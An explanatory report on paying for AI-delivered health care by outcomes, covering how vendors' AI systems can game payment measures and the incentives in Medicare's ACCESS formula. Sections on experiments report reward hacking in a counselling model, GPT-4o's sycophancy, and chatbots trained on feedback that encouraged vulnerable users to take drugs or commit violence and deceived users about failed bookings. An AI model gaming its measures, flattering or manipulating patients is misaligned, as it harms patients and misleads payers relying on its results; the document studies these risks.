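# Payment measures as optimization targets for AI that delivers health care

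## Background: how health plans pay for care delivered by AI

Health plans in the United States have begun to pay for treatment that software carries out. The software might coach a patient with high blood pressure, hold therapy conversations with someone who is depressed, or adjust a drug dose. Care-delivering AI means any software that does part of the treatment itself, with or without a clinician's review. The term excludes software that only writes notes, sends bills, or reads scans.

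The payer is the organisation that pays for the care, such as a public programme like Medicare (the federal insurance for Americans aged 65 or older and some disabled people), a private insurer, or an employer's health plan. The vendor is the company that builds or runs the software and receives the payment. The amount may depend on a payment measure, such as the share of the vendor's patients whose blood pressure came down. Companies routinely tune software to improve particular numbers. A vendor can do the same with a payment measure, and the measure can improve while the patients stay as ill as they were.

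### What the software does

High blood pressure makes a good example because doctors know how to treat it and anyone with a cuff can measure it. In May 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), an American nonprofit that evaluates health technology, held a workshop on payment with people from health systems, health plans, technology developers, investment firms, universities and federal agencies. The resulting report, *Payment for Clinical AI* (2026), divides blood pressure care into stages according to how much of the work the software does.

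Without AI, the patient records readings at home and brings them to a visit, where a clinician reviews them and decides on medication. Assistive AI follows the readings between visits and drafts dose changes, which a clinician must approve. Autonomous AI changes the dose and notifies the patient, while clinicians oversee the system but see few of the individual decisions. The economic difference is that clinicians' working hours limit how many patients can get the first two kinds of care but hardly limit the third.

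Both assistive and autonomous systems count as care-delivering AI, though some products are hard to classify as one or the other. UpDoc, a digital health company, has federal authorization for a system in which patients with type 2 diabetes exchange information with a language model and receive a medication plan. The plan follows protocols defined by clinicians, according to Hooper Lundy's *Digital Health Blog*. Utah is testing AI for prescription refills. The evidence is thinner for autonomous systems. PHTI cites randomized trials for assistive blood pressure tools, but for autonomous coaching it cites a 24-week pilot in which every participant got the program. Blood pressure fell in that pilot, but without a comparison group (similar people who did not get the program), it is impossible to tell how much of the fall the coaching caused.

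### Three ways to pay

Most American health care is paid for through fee-for-service, a payment for each visit, procedure or other service. Capitation is a fixed payment per patient for a period, however much care the patient uses. Pay-for-performance raises or lowers payment according to measured quality or results, often through a bonus or penalty applied to fees. PHTI's workshop concluded that none of these methods in its current form suits autonomous AI, but its objection to fee-for-service differed from its objection to the other two.

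Fee-for-service payment rests on the assumption that more care takes more work. Suppose a payer gives $40 for each dose adjustment. A clinician might make thirty in a day, which limits the bill to $1,200. Software could make thirty thousand, at little extra cost to the vendor beyond computing. The payer would then owe $1.2 million for that day, and some of the adjustments might be unnecessary. Assistive AI creates a milder form of the problem. If a clinician needs half the time per patient and the fee stays the same, the clinician can see more patients and total spending rises. Hughes (2026), in *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*, reported a similar warning from Mehmet Oz, who heads the Medicare agency. Oz said AI will "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, but thought later savings would make the increase worthwhile.

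The workshop's participants also saw problems with the obvious remedy of cutting the fee. Providers might stop using the software, move to services with better margins, or offer it only to patient groups for whom it was still profitable.

Capitation and pay-for-performance do not reward volume in this way, and the participants preferred both to fee-for-service. But they complained that neither gives health systems enough reason to adopt AI. A clinic has to retrain staff and pay for licences before any savings appear, and the savings may go to somebody else. Most clinics also deal with several payers on different terms, so rebuilding care around the few patients whose plans pay for results makes little sense. And when a patient's health improves after a year of many small interventions, it is hard to tell which tool was responsible.

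PHTI supports this with a survey of 276 organizations whose contracts reward them for holding down the total cost of care. Only a third had adopted digital technology for opioid addiction, a widespread chronic condition, and the figure may not apply to blood pressure. The workshop also calls for some caution, because its participants included technology developers and investors, who gain from more generous payment, and its confidentiality rule keeps readers from learning who made which point. One would expect a seller to say there is "too little incentive to adopt", but the arithmetic against fee-for-service holds regardless of who presents it.

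Capitation also pays the same amount whether the patient gets good care or hardly any. This is an old weakness, but software could make it worse because an automated weekly message costs almost nothing to send. A payer that wants to know whether its fixed payment bought any treatment still has to decide what to measure.

### The case for paying by results

Every payment rule rewards something countable. Fee-for-service rewards the number of visits, which is a poor measure of health. After decades of fee-for-service, fewer than one in four American adults with high blood pressure have it under control, according to a figure PHTI cites. A payment measure based on blood pressure could improve on that result even if it were badly flawed.

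Paying by results also makes the vendor share the financial risk, which is sensible because nobody yet knows which of these products work. If the payer buys them by the unit, patients and taxpayers bear the cost of the failures, whereas a vendor paid by results gets its full fee only when patients improve. The vendor will also know more than the payer about how to combine software with nurses or pharmacists, and it can change the mix without asking for a new billing code. If the software makes care cheaper, the payer can lower the price over time without telling anyone how to deliver the care.

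Some payment measures closely track health. Large trials have shown that drugs that lower blood pressure prevent strokes and heart attacks, so a vendor that actually lowers the blood pressure of ten thousand people has done them good, whatever its motives.

PHTI's participants wanted payment only where AI improves on what the health system would have achieved without it. They also wanted safeguards, such as a withhold (part of the payment held back until results are known) and prices that fall as use grows. PHTI presents these as protection against overuse and runaway spending. A withhold does not deter a vendor from improving the outcome measure without improving the outcome, since the vendor still collects the withheld money. PHTI also requires the outcome to be measurable, validated and directly attributable to the treatment, which helps with this problem. In PHTI's judgement, blood pressure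 control meets this requirement, but primary care mostly does not, because patients there have several conditions and see several providers.

Paying doctors for results is much older than AI, and Britain is the standard example. In 2004 the National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which gave family practices points for their performance on 146 indicators, including the share of patients with high blood pressure whose readings were below a set level. A practice could earn up to 1,050 points and was paid for each one. At the start, the scheme could account for about a quarter of a family doctor's income, an unusually large share for pay-for-performance. Researchers have studied its effects ever since.

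### Where payment stands in late 2026

The federal government now proposes to pay for some medical AI based on outcomes. *Trump's roadmap to paying for medical AI* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an eight-page roadmap issued in November 2026 by the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare. The proposal covers AI used in managing chronic disease, in prevention and screening, and in lifestyle coaching. One option would be to pay through Medicare's ACCESS model, a ten-year test of outcome-based payment that began in July 2026. The administration wants to extend the model to primary care, where PHTI's participants thought outcomes were hardest to attribute. Private payers may follow, as plans covering 165 million Americans have pledged to adopt a similar structure by 2028, according to PHTI.

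Under the roadmap, the agency would judge AI's safety and effectiveness by whether it is "better than today", meaning better than the care people actually get, including its delays and mistakes. That seems fair to patients who now wait months for an appointment. The test requires a decent estimate of how the same patients would have fared under today's care, which is harder to get than a before-and-after comparison. According to Bettelheim, the risks acknowledged in the roadmap are false statements by the software, biased algorithms, and breaches of privacy and security. These are faults in the product rather than problems with the number that determines its price.

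Officials also want to limit paperwork. One said at an industry event that the government did not want to build "a whole quality industrial complex around reporting" (Fierce Healthcare, *At CTA event, federal officials outline AI ambitions as clinicians debate risks*). But with fewer reported numbers, each one matters more, and the payer has less to check it against.

In a November 2026 payment rule, Medicare also recognized "software as a medical service" as a separate category. Medicare sets its outpatient rates by adding up physical resources such as supplies, equipment and staff time, but an algorithm uses almost none of these. *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the stopgap that the agency proposed in July to deal with this problem. The agency would label 36 billing codes as software and move 21 of them into groups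 for new technology, at roughly their 2026 rates, while it worked on a lasting method.

The proposed Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software is still fee-for-service. It largely covers software that analyses scans and tests, so most of it lies outside care-delivering AI, but it raises the same problem with volume. Becker's noted in *CMS floats new Medicare payment category for AI diagnostic software* that CMS itself expressed concern about vendors that charge hospitals for each use, or "per click".

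### What payers can measure

There are three kinds of payment measures for AI that delivers care. Symptom scores and physical readings, such as blood pressure, record how the patient is doing. Engagement measures count enrolments, log-ins, messages and completed sessions. They are appealing because the vendor's computers collect them automatically and the payer can have them the same day. Cost savings are the difference between what the payer spent on a group of patients and what it would have spent without the service. The payer can add up the first amount from its bills but has to estimate the second, because nobody observes it.

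The usual symptom scores in mental health come from two short questionnaires that patients fill in themselves, on paper or on a phone. The PHQ-9 covers depression with nine items, including low mood, poor sleep, tiredness, and thoughts of being better off dead. For each item, patients mark how often the problem has bothered them over the last two weeks: not at all (0 points), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3). The total ranges from 0 to 27. By convention, mild depression starts at 5, moderate at 10, moderately severe at 15 and severe at 20. The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety, with seven items and a total from 0 to 21. Its thresholds for mild, moderate and severe anxiety are 5, 10 and 15.

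On both questionnaires, a score of 10 is the usual cut-off for further assessment. In a 2001 study of the PHQ-9, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams compared 580 patients' scores with interviews by mental health professionals. Of the patients with major depression, 88% scored 10 or higher, and 88% of those without it scored below 10. In a 2006 study of the GAD-7 by Spitzer and colleagues, the corresponding figures for generalized anxiety disorder were 89% and 82%.

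The PHQ-9 is accurate for a short questionnaire, but a score of 10 or above is not a diagnosis of major depression. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clinic patients have major depression. The PHQ-9 will flag 88 of them and 108 of the other 900, so more than half of the people who score 10 or above do not have the condition. A drop from 10 to 9 also doesn't mark a distinct change in a patient's condition, since it can result from changing one answer from "nearly every day" to "more than half the days".

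### Proxies, Goodhart's law and gaming

A depression score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something that matters but is hard to measure. Blood pressure is also a proxy, for whether a patient will have a stroke in ten years' time. Payers have to use proxies because they must settle their accounts long before most of the health effects appear.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, made the point in 1975 about monetary policy, where statistical relationships that had looked reliable broke down when the authorities tried to use them to guide policy. Scores on a depression questionnaire can lose their value in the same way. A patient's score depends on how depressed the patient is, but also on who is asking, how the day has gone, and how the patient expects the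 answers to be used. When nothing depends on the score, nobody has much reason to influence those other factors, so a falling score usually means the patient is getting better. Once payment depends on it, those being paid have a reason to influence them, and a falling score becomes weaker evidence of improvement. How much weaker depends on how easy it is to change the score compared with treating the depression. The law describes a tendency, and some proxies remain far more reliable than others.

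Gaming is improving the payment measure without improving health, whether or not anyone breaks a rule. If a payer rewards a vendor for every patient whose blood pressure reading is below a threshold, a vendor that invents readings commits fraud, a punishable offense that involves knowing deception. A vendor whose app prompts the patient for another reading until one comes in low may break no rule, but it is still gaming the measure because the patient's health has not improved. A third vendor might concentrate on blood pressure and lower it, but overlook that the new drug makes the patient dizzy and liable to fall. That vendor's effort is honest but misdirected, because the measure omits side effects. Its readings are accurate, so the remedy is to measure more of what matters, whereas the remedy for gaming is to make the measure harder to improve without improving health.

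Unlike fraud, gaming as defined here does not depend on what anyone knew. A vendor's engineers may tune a system on the payment measure in good faith and end up with an app that asks for second readings, even though none of them decided that it should.

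## How a payment rule reaches the AI system

A contract affects an app only through people's decisions, such as what to train a model on or which of two versions to release. At least five kinds of decision can have this effect. In one, the vendor makes the payment measure the explicit target of training. The other four can lead to gaming of the measure even when nobody at the company intends it, and perhaps without anyone there noticing.

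### Five routes from contract to behaviour

The most direct way is for the vendor to train the AI system on the payment measure. In reinforcement learning, a model produces several responses to the same situation, each response receives a numerical reward, and training makes the high-reward responses more likely. A vendor whose pay depends on lower PHQ-9 scores could use the fall in a patient's score as the reward. Training would then favour any kind of conversation that tends to come before a low score, whatever the reason.

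Care companies already use reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) describe a counselling model that they trained this way at Sword Health, a digital care company. The reward came from a second model, trained on psychologists' annotations to predict which of two replies a psychologist would prefer. Slingshot AI also uses reinforcement learning for its therapy app, Ash. In *Slingshot AI Launches Ash*, Pennic (2025) writes that the app adapts to "signals from the conversation", a vague phrase. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the training draws on human feedback. Nothing in these accounts suggests that either company trains on a payment measure.

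No published system appears to have learned from PHQ-9 or GAD-7 scores, and training on them would be hard in practice. Sword's training run scored about 100,000 replies (200 rounds of 512), each soon after the model wrote it. A PHQ-9 covers two weeks, so one score would apply to dozens of messages, and a vendor would need a very large number of patients to collect as many scores.

Simulated patients remove this obstacle. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, used a language model to play a troubled user with a persona and a hidden intention. The simulator updated an emotion score between 0 and 100 after each reply, and the final score served as the reward. Training raised a small open model's average score from 13.3 to 79.2. But by default the same simulator produced both the training reward and the test score, so the result doesn't show how a real person in distress would have felt.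 The gain on casual conversation was smaller, from 37.8 to 62.1. *When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes a similar reward for a counselling agent, with extra points for moving through the stages of counselling. A developer could easily have the simulated patient fill in a PHQ-9 and use that score as the reward instead.

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), Slingshot's own pilot study of 299 adults with depression or anxiety symptoms, reports that the chatbot had no access to their survey answers. A vendor whose income depended on those answers would have a reason to give its chatbot access to them.

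A payment rule can also reach the AI system less directly, through product experiments. A software company typically gives two versions of an app to randomly chosen groups of users and keeps the one that does better on a set of metrics. Suppose a vendor tries asking the PHQ-9 questions right after a breathing exercise instead of at the start of a session. Scores come out lower, so the team keeps the change and may sincerely believe that the new version treats depression better. After a few dozen such experiments, the app contains many changes that improved the measure, and nobody has checked which ones help patients and which only affect their answers.

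The claim that a payment rule reaches a health care AI system is an inference from ordinary software practice. The best-documented case comes from a general chatbot. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting the flattery.

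OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. The new version did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on the test and trial results. It finished the rollout on a Friday and began a full withdrawal the following Monday. An earlier company statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Nobody had intended to make the model flatter users. Flattery is easy to notice, but a patient whose depression score comes out two points too low has no comparable sign of the error.

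A vendor that never trains a model can still optimize for the payment measure through its choice of models and prompts. Many products run on a language model rented from a large AI company, with a written prompt that tells it how to behave. When new models come out, the vendor might try three of them with ten prompts each and keep whichever of the thirty combinations does best on last quarter's payment measure. Like training, this optimizes for a high score, but more weakly. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, adds that a model with fixed parameters can still adapt to a reward through the text it receives. This might happen if an app put each patient's previous scores into the prompt. It is also an inference that health care vendors optimize in this way, but a vendor choosing between models would very likely look at the measure that determines its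 revenue.

Other models decide whom to contact and when. Hospitals and insurers have used such models for years to pick patients for extra help, sometimes with past spending as the training label. It is only an inference that vendors tune them on their payment measures. Suppose a vendor is paid for each patient whose systolic pressure (the upper number) falls below 140. A model trained to predict which phone calls lead to a payment will rank a patient at 143 above a patient at 185, because the patient at 143 needs only a small drop to get below 140. The patient at 185 probably has more to gain from the call. The data scientist who built the model may have meant only to avoid wasted calls.

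Finally, payers can select for gaming when they choose among vendors. Suppose twenty vendors sell products that differ for reasons unrelated to payment. If the payer renews the five with the best results, investors fund those five, and new companies copy them, then whatever features improved the measure become common, including any that do nothing for patients. The market would shift towards products that score well even if no vendor changed its software or looked at the payment measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, mention evolutionary selection as one form of pressure on a measure, and this would be the commercial version. The market for AI care is probably too young for anyone to have observed this over several rounds of contracts, so it too remains an inference.

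Evidence of good intentions is therefore of little use to a payer. An auditor could read every e-mail at a vendor, find only concern for patients, and still not know whether the app's results are real.

### Paying for one task among several

Economists first worked out the basic problem for human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered an agent who does several tasks for a principal (the party that pays) when the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

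In the model, the agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, and how hard each task is depends on the effort put into the others. If work on one task makes the other harder, the tasks are substitutes, and a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The principal should then offer a smaller bonus than if the measured task were the only one. In the extreme case where the unmeasured task is essential and effort can move freely between the two, the best contract pays a flat wage with no bonus, however accurate the measurement. The argument reverses when the tasks are complements, meaning that work on one makes the other easier.

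A bonus for blood pressure control also pays for better monitoring, because adjusting a dose requires recent readings. Asking about dizziness, low mood or trouble affording the pills competes with that work for the same few minutes of a patient's attention or a nurse's time, and the bonus doesn't reward it because it doesn't show up in any reading.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's flat-wage result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it among tasks as the principal asks. This is plausible for a nurse, but less so for a vendor that earns the same however little care it provides, as under capitation. Low-powered incentives, which tie only a small part of pay to the measure, are therefore a partial remedy at best.

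Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, studied contracts that base pay on a measure other than the principal's objective. Such contracts generally give the wrong incentives, even to an agent who doesn't mind financial risk. How far off the incentives are depends on how closely the actions that improve the measure match those that serve the objective.

Baker's condition differs from ordinary validity because it concerns what happens when somebody tries to change the score. The 2001 study of the PHQ-9 showed that the score tracked illness among people who had no particular reason to shade their answers. However well it did in that study, the PHQ-9 is a good payment measure if the easiest way to lower the score by three points is to treat the patient, but a poor one if it is easier to ask at a better moment.

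Manheim and Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four mechanisms. In the first, regressional Goodhart, a measured result is the true result plus random error, so picking the best result partly selects for favorable error. Suppose a vendor compares thirty versions of a depression app, and the random error in the results varies as much as the versions' true effects do. If the best version seems to beat the average by 2 points on the PHQ-9, its expected real lead is only about 1 point. Every inexact measure has this problem, though a real lead of 1 point is still worth having.

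Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes a measure beyond the range in which people have studied it. Lowering systolic pressure from 170 to 140 prevents strokes, but the link between lower pressure and fewer strokes may no longer hold if a system keeps lowering a frail 85-year-old's pressure towards 100.

In causal Goodhart, someone changes a measure's value in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Patients who refill their prescriptions on time tend to do better, largely because they also take the pills. If a vendor moves everyone to automatic refills by post, the refill rate goes up, but some of the pills are never taken.

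Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with its own aims. The payer pays for a better score on a measure, and the vendor changes something the payer had assumed would stay constant. The app that keeps asking for new blood pressure readings is an example if the payer wrote the contract when patients took one reading at a time. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Noise, extreme values and mistaken causes would create problems even for a vendor that cared only about its patients.

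### A small model of the vendor's choice

How much of a measured gain is real depends on what it costs to produce a real gain and what it costs to produce a false one. Suppose a vendor can put effort into treatment (t) or into moving the score (s). One unit of either improves the payment measure by one unit, but only treatment improves health. The payer pays a price p per unit. Both kinds of effort get more expensive as the vendor does more of them, with costs of ½at² and ½bs², so the vendor's profit is

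p(t + s) − ½at² − ½bs².

The vendor adds each kind of effort until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens at t = p/a and s = p/b. At those levels, b/(a + b) of the measured gain is real.

If p and a are both 1 and moving the score is hard (b = 4), the vendor supplies 1 unit of treatment and 0.25 units of score-moving, so 80% of the measured gain is real. If software cuts b to 0.5, the vendor still supplies 1 unit of treatment but 2 units of score-moving, and the real share drops to 33%. These numbers are illustrative, but b could plausibly fall, because trying a new wording on ten thousand patients costs little once the app is running, whereas a clinic would have to retrain its staff.

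| | Treatment | Score-moving | Measured gain | Real share | Vendor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score-moving impossible | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0.50 |
| b = 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 80% | 0.63 |
| b = 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 33% | 1.50 |

The price does not appear in the formula for the real share, so the payer cannot change that share by paying more or less per unit. The amount of treatment is also the same in every row of the table. Patients get the care they would have got anyway, and the payer spends 3 on it instead of 1. A vendor that refuses to move scores earns a third as much profit as one that moves them cheaply, so it will find it harder to raise money and survive.

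Patients get less treatment only when treatment and score-moving compete for a limited resource. Suppose each patient gives the app a fixed amount of time a week, enough for one unit of effort in total. If score-moving is impossible, all of that time goes to treatment. When it is possible, the most profitable split gives treatment 0.8 of the time if b = 4 and only 0.33 if b = 0.5. The measured gain is 1 in all three cases, so the payer sees no change even when patients lose two-thirds of their treatment.

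The payer's budget can also be the limited resource. In the case without a time limit, suppose b falls from 4 to 0.5 and the payer responds to the larger bill by cutting the price until spending is back at 1.25. The price falls to about 0.65, which lowers treatment to about 0.65 as well.

The model assumes that changing the score neither helps nor harms the patient. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which over-optimizing a measure is useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. The table describes the weak form, but experiments on language models have also produced the strong form.

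### Experiments on AI trained for proxies

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a proxy fails as optimization continues. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large reward model's scores as the true measure. That model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they trained smaller reward models on most of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the proxies and checked the results with the large model. Both scores rose at first, but with further optimization the proxy's score kept rising while the large model's score fell.

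They used two methods of optimization. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, involves no training of the system that writes the responses. It generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest, much as a vendor might keep the best of n prompts. For best-of-n, the true score followed the formula

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is a measure of how far the optimized system has moved from the original, α is the initial rate of real improvement and β reflects how quickly the proxy goes wrong. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance all the improvement has gone. The formula held up to n = 60,000. A vendor choosing among thirty combinations applies much less pressure than that and may well stay on the rising part of the curve, where optimizing the proxy still does some good.

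Proxies with more parameters or more training data gave better true scores. The models were weak by today's standards, and Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems capable of manipulating the proxy. Still, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have since found the same general rise and fall in methods that don't use a separate reward model.

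Reward overoptimization has now appeared in counselling. When Baldo and colleagues trained Sword's model on the psychologists' preferences alone, the reward rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the model's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. By then about 60% of the model's replies began with "Okay", up from almost none, and over 90% showed at least one of twenty habits that the reward model had apparently encouraged. Many of these habits are harmless in a single reply, which may be why they were not penalized when replies were compared two at a time.

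To remedy this, they had another language model read a sample of replies every five steps, look for habits the reward seemed to favour, and write penalties for those habits. With the penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. Retraining the reward model on the habits they had found did not solve the problem unless the penalties continued.

MindEval is also a proxy, and the study did not measure anyone's health. *PRMB* (2026) notes that little work has tested whether reward models for therapy capture its long-term goals. But Baldo and colleagues could see the decline because they had a second measure they were not training on. A payer that looks only at the payment measure would see it rise and miss such a decline.

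Putting several proxies into the reward may not fix this. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) cautions that each added component gives the model something new to exploit. For example, part of the reward for the therapy model in *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) was the similarity between the therapist's reply and the patient's message. A reply that simply repeated the patient's words would get full marks on that part, and the other components would have to outweigh that score.

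For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users as the reward. In the therapy setting, a user described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and gave a good rating if the chatbot supported acting on it. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

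That result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the simulated users rewarded bad advice. In the more informative experiment, only some users had traits that made them vulnerable, such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. Even when these users were 2% of the total, the trained chatbot encouraged them in harmful behaviour and gave everyone else sound advice. It also did this when the users' descriptions did not mention gullibility.

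Averages hide this problem. On standard tests for flattery and toxicity, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original. At that share, a payer that read the conversations of 50 randomly chosen patients would have about a 36% chance of missing the vulnerable group altogether.

Williams and colleagues tried to reduce the harmful advice by mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this had little effect. They also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in a travel-booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead.

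No real users took part, and nobody knows how many real patients would reward a chatbot for bad advice. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority is enough for the problem to arise. A payment based on symptoms might not protect that minority, because relief can be real but brief. Someone who feels better for two weeks because a chatbot approved of a relapse may report a lower PHQ-9 score, and the payer would owe the vendor for the improvement.

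## Medicare's ACCESS model and the incentives in its formula

Medicare now pays for reductions in depression scores nationwide through its ACCESS model (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions), which began on July 5, 2026 and runs until June 30, 2036. CMS's *Request for Applications* sets out the basic terms. Its *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets*, published in February 2026, gives the prices and targets that apply until the end of 2027. The two documents are detailed enough to work out what a vendor earns when one more patient improves, and how a vendor could earn that money without the patient getting better.

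### Who can take part and what Medicare pays

Each participant must be an organization enrolled in Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services, and must appoint a physician as medical director, who answers for the care and checks the results the organization reports. Software can still deliver most of the care. CMS describes one eligible kind of service as "technology-led, clinician-supervised", in which an application treats the patient directly while a clinician oversees it. Some of this software may not yet have federal authorization. CMS's *ACCESS Technical Frequently Asked Questions* describes a companion pilot called TEMPO, in which the Food and Drug Administration can let participants use certain digital devices before authorizing them, while the manufacturer collects data on how they perform.

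Patients join voluntarily, must stay for at least 90 days, and can still see any other doctor. They must have Original Medicare, which the government runs, rather than a private Medicare Advantage plan. The model has four tracks, each covering a group of related conditions. A vendor receives a fixed amount per patient per year and cannot bill ordinary fees for the same patients, so it earns no more by adjusting doses or sending messages more often.

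| Track | Main conditions | First year | Later years | Medicare's share, first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, obesity, prediabetes | $360 | $180 | $288 |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | Diabetes, kidney disease, artery disease | $420 | $210 | $336 |
| Musculoskeletal | Chronic pain in muscles and joints | $180 | None | $144 |
| Behavioural health | Depression, anxiety | $180 | $90 | $144 |

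Medicare pays 80% of each amount. The patient owes the other 20%, but a vendor may waive that share if it waives it for everyone. Medicare pays its share of a behavioural patient's first year at $12 a month for six months, then withholds the remaining $72 until the results are known. According to CMS's *Outcome-Aligned Payment (OAP) Billing Guidelines*, an automatic federal budget cut reduces every payment by 2%. The calculations below ignore that cut and assume the vendor bills for all twelve months.

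These prices suit software much better than they suit clinicians. If a clinician costs $60 an hour, $144 buys less than two and a half hours per patient per year. CMS set fairly flat prices because it reasoned that each extra activity costs little when technology delivers it. The vendor must provide "active care", which can include periodic check-ins, but CMS requires no particular type or intensity of contact beyond what is clinically appropriate.

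### What counts as a success

Every patient in the behavioural track fills in both the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 at the start and at the end. A patient who starts at 10 or more on the PHQ-9 must drop by at least 5 points, and one who starts at 10 or more on the GAD-7 must drop by at least 4. A patient who starts below 10 on either questionnaire only has to stay below 10 on it. Patients need at least 10 on either questionnaire to enter the first-year programme. Those below 10 on both can go straight into the cheaper follow-on programme if a clinician refers them and they have a recent history of depression.

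The targets produce some odd results. A patient whose PHQ-9 score falls from 20 to 15 counts as a success, although 15 is still moderately severe depression, while one who goes from 10 to 6 counts as a failure. A patient who starts at 4 can rise to 9 and still count as a success. But CMS has a good reason for measuring each patient from their own starting point. A fixed target score would encourage vendors to avoid the patients furthest from it. CMS also describes the required drop as the smallest clinically meaningful change, not as the goal of treatment. The next year's target is set from a new baseline, so the patient who finished at 15 would have to reach 10.

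A patient must meet every required target to count as a success, which makes the physical tracks harder than they look. A patient with high blood pressure must finish with a systolic pressure below 130 or at least 15 points lower than at the start, and must also meet a weight target. Patients with high cholesterol or prediabetes have further targets. If each patient had a 70% chance of meeting each of three targets, and the chances were independent, about 34% of patients would meet all three.

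The blood pressure target became stricter before the model began. The request for applications used a 10-point reduction as its example, and the February paper raised this to 15. For mental health, vendors originally had to submit the WHODAS 2.0, a 12-question survey of how well patients function in daily life, though the answers would not have affected payment at first. The February paper made the survey optional, but CMS said it still hopes to add a payment measure based on functioning later.

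Vendors must still submit one separate check on the symptom scores. At the end of the year, each behavioural health patient answers a single question about how much better or worse they feel since treatment began. The answer doesn't affect the vendor's payment, so a patient could report feeling "very much worse" and still count as a success if the two questionnaire scores had dropped far enough. CMS plans to use the answers to adjust the targets. They could also show which vendors have patients whose scores improve but who feel no better. The vendor collects these answers as well as the scores, but has less reason to influence them.

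### What one more success is worth

Medicare calculates the vendor's success rate, the share of its patients who met all their targets. If the rate is 50% or more, the vendor receives the full amount. If it is lower, Medicare divides the rate by 50% and pays that fraction of the full amount, but never less than half. The reduction applies to the whole year's payment, not just the withheld part.

For N behavioural patients in their first year, of whom S are successes, the payment is therefore

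$144 × N × (S/N ÷ 0.5),

with a minimum of $72 × N and a maximum of $144 × N. In between, N cancels out and the payment is simply $288 × S.

For a vendor with 1,000 patients, full payment is $144,000. With 400 successes, the vendor earns 40/50 of that, or $115,200. Medicare has already paid $72,000 during the year, so it releases another $43,200.

| Successes among 1,000 patients | Reduction | Vendor earns | Value of one more success |
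|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% (the cap) | $72,000 | $0 |
| 250 | 50% | $72,000 | $288 |
| 400 | 20% | $115,200 | $288 |
| 499 | 0.2% | $143,712 | $288 |
| 500 | None | $144,000 | $0 |
| 800 | None | $144,000 | $0 |

When 40% of patients succeed, the average payment is about $115 per patient, but each additional patient who reaches the success threshold adds $288, more than the $180 price of the service. The same calculation gives $576 for a first-year patient in the early cardio-kidney-metabolic track and $672 in the track for diabetes and kidney disease.

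If the anxiety target has already been met, a depressed patient who started at 14 and now scores 10 needs to improve by one more point to count as a success. A one-step change in a single answer would be enough. The vendor earns $288 whether that change comes from real improvement or from asking on a better day.

Below 25%, the formula gives a vendor no reason to improve. A vendor that spends $40 per patient and helps nobody still collects $72, at least for a while. CMS can expel participants for poor results, and this threat probably matters more to a failing vendor than the formula does.

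Once a vendor's success rate passes 50%, another recovery earns it no bonus. A vendor would still want some margin, because the observed rate varies by chance. With 1,000 patients and an underlying rate of 50%, the observed rate would usually fall between 47% and 53%, and a smaller vendor needs a wider margin. But a vendor that comfortably expects to reach 60% has no immediate financial reason to spend money on the other 40% of its patients, who may well be the sickest. CMS says on its page about the model that the threshold will increase with each year of participation, although the February paper keeps it at 50% for everyone through 2027.

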